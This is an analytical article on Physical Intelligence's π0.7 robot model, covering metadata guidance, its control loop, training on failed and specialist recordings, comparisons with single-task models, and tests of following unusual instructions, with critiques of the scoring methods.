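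For X-VLA, one of the three models, leaving the request out improved success in all three training runs. For SmolVLA, including it helped in one run and hurt in two. These results are only a partial guide to π0.7, because Yan and colleagues had labeled every fine-tuning demonstration with a 5. By the end of training, the tag no longer distinguished good demonstrations of those tasks from bad ones. π0.7 has no such fine-tuning stage. Still, their experiment suggests that the highest value for a field is not always the best one, so it is worth testing others.

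### Turning up the effect of the metadata

A label in the prompt may influence the robot's movement less than the user would like. Classifier-free guidance, a method developed for image generators in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), can strengthen that influence. It compares the model's predictions with and without the label, then shifts the prediction further in the direction of the difference.

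This needs two predictions, one conditional on the label and one unconditional. Ho and Salimans obtained both from a single network by deleting the label from some of the training examples. π0.7's dropout does the same, so guidance requires no extra training. Physical Intelligence gives the formula as

∇ log π(a | o, C) + β · (∇ log π(a | o, C) − ∇ log π(a | o, C₀))

As before, a is the chunk, o the observations and C the prompt. C₀ is the prompt with some part removed, and β is the guidance weight. The symbol ∇ log π stands for the direction in which to change the chunk to make it more probable. In terms of the directions v that the action expert predicts, each denoising step uses

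v(C) + β · (v(C) − v(C₀))

Suppose the expert predicts a direction of 1.0 for one number in the chunk with the metadata and 0.9 without it. With β = 1.3, the step uses 1.0 + 1.3 × (1.0 − 0.9) = 1.13, which is more than the 1.0 predicted with the metadata. With β = 0, the step uses 1.0, so guidance has no effect.

The shirt example shows what this does to the choice between behaviors. In the ideal case, guidance multiplies the probability of each behavior by

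(probability with the label / probability without it)^β

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lifting by the corners gets 0.90 × (0.90 / 0.48)^1.3, which is about 2.04. Lifting by the middle gets 0.10 × (0.10 / 0.52)^1.3, or about 0.012. After rescaling, the robot lifts by the corners more than 99% of the time, up from 90%. Guidance has removed most of the lucky habits that the label let through.

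Ho and Salimans found that this kind of amplification makes individual pictures better but more alike. The loss of variety is a drawback for an image generator, but it matters less for a robot because, as Pan and colleagues observe, a robot needs only one movement that works.

In principle, guidance can amplify any part of the prompt that dropout sometimes removes during training. Physical Intelligence applies it to the episode metadata in dexterous tasks, with weights of 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. To save time, its software puts the prompt with and without the metadata into one sequence, as two branches that cannot attend to each other, and computes both predictions in a single pass.

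Higher weights carry a risk. *π\*0.6* warns that strong guidance can push movements to the edge of what the model has learned and make them overly aggressive, and it recommends weights between 1.5 and 2.5. The two papers write the formula differently, however. In the older one, the sum starts from the unconditional prediction:

v(C₀) + β · (v(C) − v(C₀))

Here a weight of 1 means no amplification, and a weight of 2.3 has the same effect as 1.3 in π0.7's formula. If the formulas are taken literally, π0.7 uses somewhat stronger guidance than its predecessor. But the recommended ranges are so close that the company may have kept the old convention in its software and printed a different one. Under the old convention, a weight of 1.3 would raise the share of corner lifts in the example to about 95% instead of 99%.

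### The control loop

Physical Intelligence sets out the whole procedure as an algorithm. Before the robot moves, the software prepares a first prompt and a first chunk:

1. It receives the camera images, the task instruction, the metadata and the control mode.
2. It gets the first subtask from a person or from the high-level policy.
3. The world model draws the first subgoal images.
4. π0.7 receives the complete prompt and produces a 50-step chunk, with guidance if the user wants it.

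It then repeats three operations at every time step:

1. If the subtask has changed, or four seconds have passed since the last subgoal images, it asks the world model for new ones.
2. If the robot has carried out 15 or 25 steps since the last computation, it asks π0.7 for a new chunk. Real-time chunking fits the start of this chunk to the movement already under way.
3. The robot carries out the next step of its current chunk.

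The four-second limit comes from SuSIE. SuSIE let its policy run for a fixed number of steps and then drew a new picture, whereas π0.7's software runs the high-level policy and the world model in parallel, in their own threads. π0.7 uses the latest available text and pictures.

In the vegetable peeler example, the robot runs at 50 steps per second and starts a new chunk every half second. At three seconds, it has picked up the peeler, and a person tells it to peel the zucchini. The world model starts generating new pictures immediately, but they arrive only at 4.25 seconds. Until then, the arms keep moving and π0.7 has to handle a mismatch, because the prompts for its next two or three chunks contain the new instruction but the old pictures, which show a gripper closing on a peeler.

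The new subgoal images are also slightly out of date when they arrive, because the world model generated them from a scene that is now 1.25 seconds old. This matters little if the zucchini is lying still on a cutting board. If it has rolled away, the images show it in the wrong place, and the robot may have to work with them for another four seconds or more before the next set is ready. The published algorithm does not check whether a generated image is plausible. To guard against a bad one, π0.7 relies on the subtask text and current camera images, which are also in the prompt, and on its training on flawed images.

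## What was it trained on, and how can poor data help?

π0.7 learned from many recordings that a robotics team would normally discard. Alongside good demonstrations, Physical Intelligence trained it on failed attempts, on successes with many mistakes in them, and on recordings of older models controlling the robots. The episode metadata in the prompt are meant to keep the bad recordings from doing harm. The company also ran experiments to find out how much the labels, the older models' recordings and the variety of tasks each contribute.

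### The data sources

The training mixture contains:

- demonstrations that people recorded on many kinds of robot, mobile and fixed, with one arm or two, in labs, in mock homes on the company's premises and in real homes
- autonomous recordings, in which an earlier model controlled the robot
- human corrections, in which a person took over from a model partway through an attempt
- open-source robot datasets
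- first-person video of people doing tasks
- tasks with no robot movements in them, such as locating objects in pictures, answering questions about images, predicting text and captioning videos.

Physical Intelligence's paper does not say how many hours or episodes of data π0.7 was trained on, what share came from each source, or how many tasks the data covers. The nearest published figure is for the model's predecessor, which *π\*0.6* says was pre-trained on "tens of thousands of hours" of demonstrations. Failed attempts could make up 2% of π0.7's data or 40%, so another team trying to copy the training method would have to work out the proportions for itself.

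Video of people contains no joint positions or gripper commands, so it needs processing before a robot model can learn movements from it. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Physical Intelligence developed with the Georgia Institute of Technology. People wore a camera on the head and, in some recordings, one on each wrist. Software tracked the head's motion and the positions of points on the hands, and treated the palm and two of the fingers as a robot's gripper. It did not estimate when the hand opened or closed, which is hard to judge from video, so the model had to learn this from robot data.

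The researchers recorded three to five hours of video of people doing each task, then fine-tuned π0.5 on an even mix of this video and robot data for the most similar task. In one test, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, and only the video showed someone sorting them by color. Sorting accuracy was 57% with robot data alone and 78% with the video added. Success at tidying a spice rack in a kitchen that appeared only in the video rose from 32% to 71%. The π0.7 paper doesn't say whether π0.7 processes human video in the same way.

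First-person video may be more than a supplement to robot data. *HumanScale* (2026) compared 5,000 hours of such video with 5,000 hours of robot data for pretraining another type of robot model, and the video led to better generalization. However, the researchers had selected the video for its variety of objects, skills and settings, which could account for some of the advantage.

### Why keep a failed attempt?

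Teams that train robots by imitation often keep only the cleanest recordings, preferably ones that all use the same strategy, so that the network has only good behavior to copy. Physical Intelligence objects that this filtering is laborious, has to be redone for every task and throws away useful information.

A recording of a failed attempt to fold a shirt may include 30 seconds of competent work before the robot drops a sleeve. It also shows the table afterward, a situation that skilled operators' demonstrations rarely cover. If the robot picks the sleeve up again, the recording includes an example of a recovery. Even if it doesn't, the mistake label lets the network learn which movements to avoid.

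Autonomous recordings are particularly useful because they contain the mistakes that models make, which can differ from those of a human operator. They also took little extra effort to collect, since the company had already run the robots to evaluate its earlier models. In the π\*0.6 tests, people had also judged each attempt on several measures of quality.

According to *π\*0.6*, human corrections help with large mistakes but do little for subtler qualities such as speed. Taking over interrupts the robot, and even expert operators don't correct it consistently.

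An experiment in the same paper gives some support for labeling poor data rather than filtering it out. The company trained models by different methods on the same recordings of robots folding T-shirts and shorts. One method, advantage-weighted regression, gives poor movements little or no weight, which comes close to filtering them out. The resulting model succeeded reasonably often but was much slower than the one trained on all the movements, each labeled "positive" or "negative". The comparison was not quite even, because only the labeled model had also used such labels in pre-training.

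### Distilling the specialists

Some of the autonomous recordings show robots that were very good at their tasks. These recordings were made while the company trained the π\*0.6 specialists in rounds. In each round, the current model attempted the task many times, people judged the results, and the company trained the next version on all the recordings so far.

For T-shirts and shorts, each round consisted of 300 attempts on four robots, without human corrections. Two rounds raised throughput by 50%. For building boxes, each round consisted of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but was double its starting level after the second.

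Physical Intelligence added data from this process to π0.7's training mixture. This is called distillation, where one model learns by imitating the output of another. It let π0.7 pick up the results of reinforcement learning without going through it, and learn from several specialists at once.

The metadata help the network reproduce the specialists' behavior. Suppose a task has 1,000 recordings. People made 700 of them, each lasting 90 to 150 seconds, and a specialist made the other 300, each lasting 60 to 90 seconds. When the robot is working, the speed label is set to the 15th percentile of these lengths, about 75 seconds, which only the specialist achieved. The prompt does not identify the specialist, but requesting 75 seconds and quality 5 leads the network to imitate the specialist's better attempts.

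The weaker attempts from early rounds are also useful because they give the network a contrast with the good ones. A team that keeps only the final specialist's successes loses this contrast.

The idea of training a general model on recordings from specialist policies is older than π0.7. *RLDG* (2024) describes using reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each precise task, such as plugging in a particular connector, and then fine-tuning a general model on recordings of those policies. For long tasks, it also suggests using reinforcement learning only for the most delicate part and human demonstrations for the rest. Physical Intelligence skips the separate fine-tuning stage and mixes the specialists' recordings with all its other data.

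Distillation can explain how π0.7 makes good espresso and folds laundry neatly, but not how it succeeds at a task that no specialist has practiced. In a footnote, Physical Intelligence states that it excluded from the training data autonomous recordings of every task it used to test generalization, including those reported in the paper. Otherwise, an older model's attempts to load an air fryer could have been included, and π0.7 would have practiced a task that it supposedly performed without training. The exclusion applies only to autonomous recordings, so demonstrations and public datasets can still contain similar actions. The company later found a few recordings that involve air fryers.

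### Adding more data of lower quality

The most direct test of whether poor data can help involved folding T-shirts and shorts. Physical Intelligence rated its human operators' recordings by speed and fold quality, then made four training sets from the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and from all of them. It trained two models from scratch on each set, one with episode metadata and one without.

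Models trained with metadata kept improving as the training set grew, even though the data's average quality fell. When the metadata was left out, adding the weaker recordings could make the model worse.

The invented shirt recordings from the explanation of the prompt show why this might happen. Lifting by the corners was the better grasp there, and it was much more common in the 300 best recordings than in the other 700. If each model reproduces the proportions in its data exactly, and the weaker recordings are all alike, the results are as follows:

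| Recordings used | Share lifted by the corners | Good folds without labels | Good folds when asked for quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 30% | 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Best 50% | 66% | 80% | about 90% |
| Best 80% | 53% | 74% | about 90% |
| All | 48% | 72% | about 90% |

Here, the labels stop the poor recordings from doing harm, but the last column never rises. In the real experiment, the labeled models did improve with each larger set, so they must have learned something from the weaker recordings that they hadn't learned well enough from the best ones. It may have been how cloth behaves in unusual positions or how to recover from a bad grasp, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

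Both models in each pair trained on the same recordings, so the difference between them comes from the labels, apart from random variation between training runs. The effect of the poor recordings is harder to isolate because each larger set contains both more data and worse data. To compare the value of an hour of mediocre folding with that of another hour of excellent folding, a team deciding what to collect next would have to add the same amount of each to separate copies of the same starting set.

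The test also covers only one task and recordings by human operators. Failures by a robot running an old model may be more or less useful than a person's clumsy folds.

### Removing the metadata or the autonomous recordings

In a separate experiment that does include the autonomous recordings, Physical Intelligence compared the full π0.7 with two reduced versions on the four tasks from π\*0.6: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and building a box. One version had no episode metadata in its prompt. The other had the metadata but was trained without any autonomous evaluation recordings.

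| | With autonomous recordings | Without autonomous recordings |
|---|---|---|
| With metadata | Full π0.7, best results | Worse on all four tasks |
| Without metadata | Worse on all four tasks | No result reported |

The largest differences were in throughput, which falls when a robot gets slower, even if it succeeds just as often. For example, a robot that succeeds in 90% of its attempts completes 18 jobs an hour if each attempt takes three minutes, but only 13.5 if each takes four.

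Both reduced versions could be expected to work more slowly. The model without metadata has no speed label, so its prompt includes no instruction to work fast. Removing the autonomous recordings takes the specialists' quick attempts out of the training data, and it could also change the prompt. In the example with 1,000 recordings, only the 700 human demonstrations would remain, and the 15th percentile would rise from about 75 seconds to about 99. If the company recalculated the speed label without the autonomous recordings, it was asking that robot to work more slowly. The paper doesn't specify which label it used.

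Physical Intelligence concludes that training on evaluation data, combined with metadata, is "critical" for π0.7's performance on these tasks. The full recipe worked better than either reduced version, but the results do not separate the causes.

The autonomous recordings include the work of highly trained specialists as well as the failures of weaker models. The experiment removed both, so the improvement could come almost entirely from imitating the specialists. Removing only the failures would show whether they contribute anything. Removing an equal amount of other data instead would help show whether the model got worse simply because it had less to learn from.

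It is also unclear what changed in the version without metadata. Physical Intelligence says this version omits the metadata from the prompt, which could mean a new model trained without the labels or the same model run without them. If it was the same model, the result would show that asking for good behavior helps, but not that the labels improved the training. In either case, the robot would also lose the classifier-free guidance that π0.7 applies to the metadata in dexterous tasks, which could explain part of the decline.

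The table's empty cell, for a model with neither metadata nor autonomous recordings, matters to the company's argument that labels make poor data usable. If that model did better than one with the recordings but no metadata, the unlabeled recordings would have hurt performance. The folding experiment found this kind of harm with human demonstrations, so it is plausible here too.

### Removing the most varied data

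Both of those experiments measured performance on tasks in the training data. To find out what helps with new tasks, Physical Intelligence removed the 20% of its robot data with the highest task diversity and tested the resulting model on some of its short new tasks. That group includes pressing down a French press plunger, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones.

The model trained without the most varied recordings might have done worse simply because it had less data. To check, the company trained another version without a randomly chosen 20% of the data, so that both had the same amount. On every task, this version and the full π0.7 did significantly better than the model without the most varied recordings.

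This is the best controlled of the company's data experiments, and it shows that performance on new tasks depends on which recordings are used as well as how many. A thousand recordings of different chores probably improve generalization more than another thousand of folding shirts.

Kareer and colleagues reached a compatible result with human video. They pretrained models on increasingly varied robot data, then fine-tuned each one with and without the video. The video clearly helped only the models whose pretraining had covered enough scenes, tasks and robots. In these models, the activations for human and robot recordings also overlapped more, which suggests that the models had begun to represent a hand and a gripper similarly. But the amount of pretraining data grew along with its variety, so either could explain the result. Physical Intelligence's random removal avoids this problem.

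The removal test does not fully isolate the effect of variety, because the most varied recordings may also most resemble the new tasks. Suppose the dataset contains 50 recordings of a robot pushing down something much like a French press plunger, all of them in the most varied 20%. Removing a random 20% of the data would leave about 40 of these recordings, but removing the most varied 20% would leave none. The model trained without the most varied data would then do worse at the French press even if variety itself had no effect.

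The paper doesn't say how it measured task diversity, so outsiders can't estimate how large this effect might be. One way to check would be to remove only the recordings that most resemble each test task. If π0.7 could still press the plunger, that would be much stronger evidence that it had combined what it learned from less similar recordings. The paper's test also left out the longer kitchen tasks and the shirt folding on the UR5e arms, so it is unknown how much varied data contributed to the company's two best-known results.

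## Does one general model match models trained for a single task?

Before π0.7, the best results usually came from fine-tuning a separate model for each job. Building a versatile robot this way takes a lot of work, because each new job needs its own data, training run and tests. A robot that makes coffee and then folds towels also has to switch models in between.

Physical Intelligence compared a single π0.7 network with specialist models on 14 tasks to test whether it needed extra training for each one. The specialists for four tasks were trained through practice, using reinforcement learning. Those for the other ten had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy recorded examples.

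### How Recap trained the specialists

The strongest competitors were the π\*0.6 specialists, which the company trained with a reinforcement-learning method it calls Recap. Recap starts with a general model and fine-tunes it on human demonstrations of one task. The robot then attempts the task hundreds of times, sometimes with a person taking over to correct a mistake, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. A second network, the value function, learns from these attempts to estimate how many steps remain. Each movement is labeled "positive" or "negative" depending on whether it beats that estimate by a large enough margin. When the robot is in use, the prompt always includes the label "positive". Engineers can repeat the cycle, starting each time from the original general model so that errors don't build up.

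The value function is there to find out which movement caused a failure. *π\*0.6* gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The real mistake may have come much earlier, when the robot grasped the handle at the wrong angle. Recap looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second, and calculates

advantage = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50

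where V is minus the estimated number of remaining steps. Suppose the estimate before the grasp is 2,000 steps. After a good grasp it might be 1,900, so the advantage is −1,900 + 2,000 − 50 = 50. After a grasp at a bad angle it might rise to 2,300, for an advantage of −350. The bad grasp gets a low score before the robot has even reached the machine.

The margin for a "positive" label depends on the task. During fine-tuning, the company usually set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts it used about 10%, because the robot already succeeded reliably at that task but worked slowly.

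Each specialist needed a lot of practice. According to *π\*0.6*, the espresso specialist went through a single round of 414 autonomous attempts and 429 that included human corrections. The specialist for varied laundry had 450 autonomous attempts and 287 with corrections. These two tasks gained the most from practice. The finished specialists succeeded in at least 90% of attempts on every task except varied laundry. One made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another assembled and labeled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

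### Espresso, boxes and laundry

π0.7 faced the specialists on the four tasks from the Recap experiments. The time limits below come from those earlier experiments, and the scoring rules from the tests of π0.7.

| Task | What counts as a success | Time limit for the specialists | π0.7's throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item from a basket, neatly folded and stacked on the other laundry | 200 s | Competitive |
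| Button-up shirt | The same, for the hardest item in the varied laundry | 500 s | Higher |
| Double espresso | Coffee ground and tamped, portafilter locked in the right place, shot extracted, cup on its saucer and moved to the right, all in order | 200 s | Competitive |
| Box building | A flat sheet folded into a box without major damage | 600 s | Higher |

The throughput column compares successes per hour:

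throughput = success rate × 3,600 / average seconds per attempt

Physical Intelligence divides π0.7's throughput by the specialist's, so a score of 1 means they are equal. If a specialist takes 240 seconds per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, it completes 12 jobs an hour. A model with the same success rate that takes 200 seconds completes 14.4 and scores 1.2, but so does one that takes 175 seconds and succeeds only 70% of the time. A café might prefer the slower of these two if every failure spills coffee, so the success rates are useful too. According to the company's web announcement, π0.7's success rates were the same as the specialists'.

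The company published these results as bar charts, without exact figures or the number of attempts. Without that number, it is hard to judge a claim that two models perform equally well. If each model made 20 attempts and both had a true success rate of 90%, their measured rates could easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance.

Physical Intelligence suggests that the poor recordings in π0.7's training data helped it work faster than the specialists it had partly learned from, because those recordings covered more of the situations a robot can get into. π0.7 also had other advantages. It ran with a speed label for episodes faster than most of those in the training data. It has a memory of recent images, which the π\*0.6 specialists lacked. It used classifier-free guidance on dexterous tasks, while the specialists ran without guidance by default in their original tests. Any of these could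 make a robot faster, even if learning many tasks at once did not help.

The box result needs extra caution. The π0.7 test ended once the box was folded, but in the Recap experiments the robot also had to label the box and stack it in a crate, and the remaining failures were especially common during stacking. The comparison is fair if the company scored the specialist on folding alone, but the paper doesn't specify this.

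π0.7 also got a few settings of its own for each task. The speed label came from recordings of that task, and the company used three different guidance weights. If its staff tried all three and kept the best one for each task, they did a little tuning, though far less than fine-tuning a network.

### Tasks learned from demonstrations

Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 on six more tasks with versions of π0.6, each given supervised fine-tuning for one task. The tasks were making a peanut butter sandwich, turning an inside-out T-shirt right side out and folding it, driving through a self-closing door, slicing a zucchini, peeling fruit and vegetables, and replacing the bag in a trash can. The company reports that π0.7 closely matched all six specialists in task progress.

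The sandwich, the shirt and the door came from a set of challenges that Benjie Holson proposed on a blog. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned π0.6 for these and other challenges, with less than nine hours of data for most of them. Across the whole set, the robots averaged 72% task progress but succeeded only 52% of the time. The company acknowledged that the robots were often inconsistent and that it could have done more to improve them. Specialists like these are easier to match than ones that have practiced a task hundreds of times.

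The same experiments show how much the specialists already depended on broad training on robot data. When Physical Intelligence fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model without π0.6's robot training, the model never succeeded at any of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. The open question was whether a general model still needed the final stage of fine-tuning.

The full scoring list for peeling shows how generous task progress can be:

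| Peeling fruit and vegetables | Points |
|---|---|
| Picks up the peeler | 1 |
| Peels up to 25% | 1 |
| Peels 25–50% | 1 |
| Peels 50–75% | 1 |
| Peels more than 75% | 1 |
| Puts the fruit or vegetable in the bowl | 1 |
| Scrapes 25–50% of the scraps into the trash can | 1 |
| Scrapes 50–75% of the scraps into the trash can | 1 |
| Scrapes more than 75% of the scraps into the trash can | 1 |

A robot that peels only 60% of a cucumber but does everything else perfectly earns eight of the nine points, or 89%. A robot that leaves a fifth of the skin on can still get full marks.

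### Tasks that need memory

In most of the tasks so far, the robot can work out what to do next from what its cameras show. Swapping three mugs is harder because the robot also has to remember which mugs it has used. One mug starts on the drip tray of a coffee machine, and the robot has to put each of the other two there in turn, returning the used ones to the table. After the robot removes the second mug, all three are on the table, and the cameras don't show which one hasn't been used.

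Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 on this and three other tasks with versions of π0.6 that had the MEM memory system and supervised fine-tuning. The other tasks were opening the correct drawer on the first try to retrieve a hidden object, putting exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder, and cleaning a phone booth window without leaving drops behind. π0.7 did about as well as the specialists or better on all four.

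These results are also in task progress, which is a rough measure of memory. A robot with no memory might handle the mugs perfectly but pick one of the three at random each time. If its attempt ended at the first wrong choice, it would complete the task only 22% of the time (2/3 × 1/3), but it would average 64% progress because it would get points for the moves before its mistake.

The scoring list for the beans has a similar problem:

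| Scooping coffee beans | Points |
|---|---|
| Opens the grinder | 1 |
| Grasps the scoop | 1 |
| Pours in the first full scoop | 1 |
| Pours in the second full scoop | 1 |
| Closes the lid | 1 |

The task calls for exactly two scoops. A robot that loses count and stops after one still scores 80%, and the published scoring list has no penalty for adding a third.

It is also unclear what π0.7 used as memory. Its image history goes back about five seconds, and moving a mug to the machine and back could easily take longer. Torne and colleagues extended the history to as much as 54 seconds when they fine-tuned models for particular tasks. π0.7 had no such fine-tuning, but it could have relied on the text in its prompt. A high-level policy choosing the next step receives a list of earlier steps, which could show that one scoop is already in the grinder. If a person supplied the steps instead,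 that person would be keeping count. Physical Intelligence doesn't specify which happened in the memory tests, or whether π0.7 received step instructions at all.

### Learning from the specialists' own recordings

π0.7's training data covered all the dexterous tasks in these comparisons, and for the four Recap tasks it included recordings of the specialist models' attempts during training. To match this performance on a new task, a company would probably still need to collect demonstrations, run Recap and add the recordings to the training data for its next general model.

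Training one network on many tasks can make it worse at each of them, because the tasks compete for the same parameters. π0.7 shows little sign of this on the 14 tasks, so a company could replace many single-task models with one and maintain only that. But these tests don't show whether the model can combine skills, because a network that had stored 14 separate skills and couldn't combine them could also pass.

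The comparisons also don't show whether fine-tuning still helps. All the specialists were the company's own versions of π0.6, so π0.7 may match them because general models no longer benefit much from specializing, or because it is a better model than π0.6. The company could test this by using Recap to train π0.7 further on espresso and comparing the result with the original π0.7. The company mentions reinforcement learning as a way to improve π0.7 on new tasks, but has not reported a specialist built on π0.7. If such a specialist were much faster, a café might still want one for a robot that makes coffee all day, even if a household robot with dozens of chores didn't need one.

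## Does it follow instructions it has not met before?

A robot that can do dozens of chores has to follow its instructions to do the right one. Many robot models do this badly, even in familiar scenes. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 with sequences of instructions in unfamiliar homes, with odd descriptions of objects, and with requests to do the opposite of what robots did in the training data. It did better than π0.5 and π0.6 in all three tests, but in one of them it depended heavily on a separate network that generates subgoal images.

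### When the picture predicts the task

Robot recordings tend to pair each scene with one task. An operator might spend a day in one kitchen moving food from the fridge to the microwave. Every recording from that day has the same instruction, so a network can predict the movements from the camera images alone, and training doesn't require it to learn what the words mean. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chest of drawers, where a model may learn to open a drawer regardless of the instruction if that is the most likely task.

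Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the instruction ℓ reveals about the movement a, given the images v. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the same images. If four tasks are equally common in a kitchen, the right side is 2 bits. If 990 of 1,000 recordings have one instruction and the other ten share a second one, it is 0.08 bits, and a network that ignored the instruction would still choose the right task 99% of the time.

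Lian and colleagues measured the effect using LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks that many researchers use to fine-tune and test robot models. They trained a model on it without any instructions and compared its success rate with that of a model trained normally.

| Part of LIBERO | Tasks per scene | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | One | 97.8% | 90.2% |
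| Object | One | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | One | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | Several | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The instructions made little difference until the same scene allowed several tasks, so a high success rate on the first three parts is poor evidence that a model understands language.

Models trained with instructions also repeat familiar tasks when given new instructions. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, took a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO and gave it new instructions in the familiar scenes. It completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the old one in 60.9%. On one group of tasks, removing the object the robot was trained to pick up raised success from 24.4% to 54.4%.

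Sometimes a model uses the words of an instruction, but in the wrong way. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, and left the instruction unchanged. A fine-tuned π0.5 usually reached for the object's old position, and by a strict count it reached the object in only 29 of 200 attempts. But attention from the object's name inside the network had shifted to the new position.

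The words can affect the movement directly or through the image tokens, which pick up information about the named object. Correct reaches fell from 29 to 0 when Zhang and colleagues blocked the route through the image, and rose from 29 to 64 when they blocked the direct route. The model could locate the object, but the instruction also worked like a label for a memorized place, and that place usually determined where the arm went.

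More varied data should weaken such habits, but data is only part of the explanation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same recordings and found that some followed irrelevant visual cues, such as the camera angle, far more often than others. Changing only the vision-language backbone made a large difference. π0.6 is therefore a fairer comparison for π0.7 than π0.5 is, because π0.6 and π0.7 share the Gemma3 backbone, while π0.5 uses the older PaliGemma.

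### Sequences of instructions in unfamiliar homes

The broadest of the three tests took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence set up 14 scenarios, each with a goal that the robot could reach by following three to six instructions in order. The scenarios involved tidying and rearranging objects, using furniture and cleaning up spills. The rooms were messy on purpose, so that the robot could do many things in each one and had to rely on the instruction to choose between them.

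The score was the share of instructions the robot followed correctly. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6, and the company describes its success rates as high. The paper plots the scores for all three instruction-following tests as bar charts and gives no percentages in its text.

A robot can do well on this measure and still fail to finish many jobs. If it follows each instruction correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a sequence of five without a mistake only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

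In an unfamiliar kitchen, π0.7 could not find a spoon by returning to where it had been during training, as the fine-tuned π0.5 could with objects in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. It had to locate the spoon in the camera images. The unfamiliar rooms are less informative about how unusual the instructions were. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that its training data is too broad to tell how new any given instruction is, and it designed the next test with that problem in mind.

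### The object one would use to eat soup

The second test used two sets of instructions for picking up and arranging objects on a table. The standard instructions, such as "pick up the spoon" or "put the spoon to the left of the fork", resembled those in the training data. The complex ones described objects indirectly or required comparisons, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", "pick up the largest bowl on the table" and "pick up the fruit on the largest plate".

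All the models succeeded on the standard instructions. On the complex ones, π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6, and adding generated subgoal images improved its performance further.

The standard instructions serve as a control. Picking up a spoon takes the same movement whether a person names it or describes its use, so the earlier models' difficulty with the second request came from identifying the object, not from grasping it.

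A model can make a correct choice without having connected a word to an object. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 followed instructions about position every time but instructions about color only 5% of the time. The word "red" had become a trigger for moving the arm down, wherever the red object was. This kind of trigger probably doesn't explain π0.7's results on the complex instructions. Few if any robot recordings would link eating soup to a particular movement, and which fruit is on the largest plate depends on how someone has laid the table.

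This knowledge probably comes from the backbone's pretraining, as with RT-2 and the photograph of Taylor Swift. π0.7 goes further because some of its instructions take two steps to work out, such as finding the largest plate and then the fruit on it. In both cases, though, only the choice of target is new, and the robot then makes a movement it was trained on.

### Dishes in the trash

The third test gave the robot an instruction that contradicted its training data. In Physical Intelligence's recordings of clearing a table, trash goes into a trash can and dishes go into a bussing bin, a tub that restaurant staff use to collect dirty plates. In the test, the company told the robot to put the trash in the bussing bin and the dishes in the trash can.

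| | Into the trash can | Into the bussing bin |
|---|---|---|
| Trash | In the training task | Only in the test |
| Dishes and utensils | Only in the test | In the training task |

The 12 objects were seven dishes or utensils and five pieces of trash, such as foil and a chip bag. The robot earned a point for each object it put in the requested container. A robot that sorted them in its usual way would score zero. One that dropped everything into the trash can would score seven, or 58%, so only a score well above 58% would show that the robot was following both halves of the instruction.

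The other reversed task involved a plate of frozen food. The company had recorded robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave and had collected no data of the opposite. Now the robot had to take the plate out of the microwave and store it in the fridge. This was worth six points:

- opening and closing the microwave (2)
- taking out the plate (1)
- opening and closing the fridge (2)
- putting the plate in the fridge (1).

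A middling score again means little, because the habitual task also involves opening and closing both appliances. A robot could earn four of the six points, or 67%, without touching the food.

Physical Intelligence reports that the earlier models struggled with these tasks and that π0.7 did significantly better. For the fridge task, however, it describes the generated subgoal images as "critical for success". π0.7 could not overcome this habit reliably from the words alone. (Whether a robot should obey an order to throw away the dishes is a separate question.)

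### Why a picture helped when words did not

Given an instruction such as "put the plate in the fridge", the world model generates an image of the plate on a fridge shelf. π0.7 then only has to find a movement that leads to that scene, which it can do without detecting that the request is unusual.

The inequality from *LangForce* suggests why a picture might be harder to ignore than a sentence. If every recording in a kitchen has the same instruction, the words add no information to what the cameras show. A picture of the scene up to four seconds later nearly always does, because the arm never takes exactly the same path twice. π0.7 could therefore reduce its training errors by using the subgoal images, even in its most repetitive recordings.

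The world model might have developed the same habit, since it also trained on some of the company's robot recordings. Physical Intelligence says the model could still draw the right picture because it was pretrained on images from the web. An image generator trained on a huge variety of scenes and captions would not be especially likely to show food always leaving the fridge.

This suggests that in the fridge task, much of the understanding came from the world model. The system as a whole followed the instruction, but π0.7 itself may have been following a picture the world model generated. Without the world model, the robot would probably fail at this task.

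Alternatively, π0.7 may have represented the request correctly but not used that representation to control the arm, much as the fine-tuned π0.5 could locate an object but reached for its old place. The picture would then have strengthened a signal that was already there. Physical Intelligence could look for this signal by blocking attention routes in π0.7, as Zhang and colleagues did with π0.5.

π0.7 beat its predecessors on the complex descriptions even without subgoal images, so the world model can't explain all of its advantage. The fridge task may have been harder because it reversed an entire sequence. In the bussing task, the robot moves one object at a time between containers it can already use, and only the destination changes. In the fridge task, even the first step conflicts with what the robot learned, because the recorded task begins at the other appliance.

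### Old movements, new combinations

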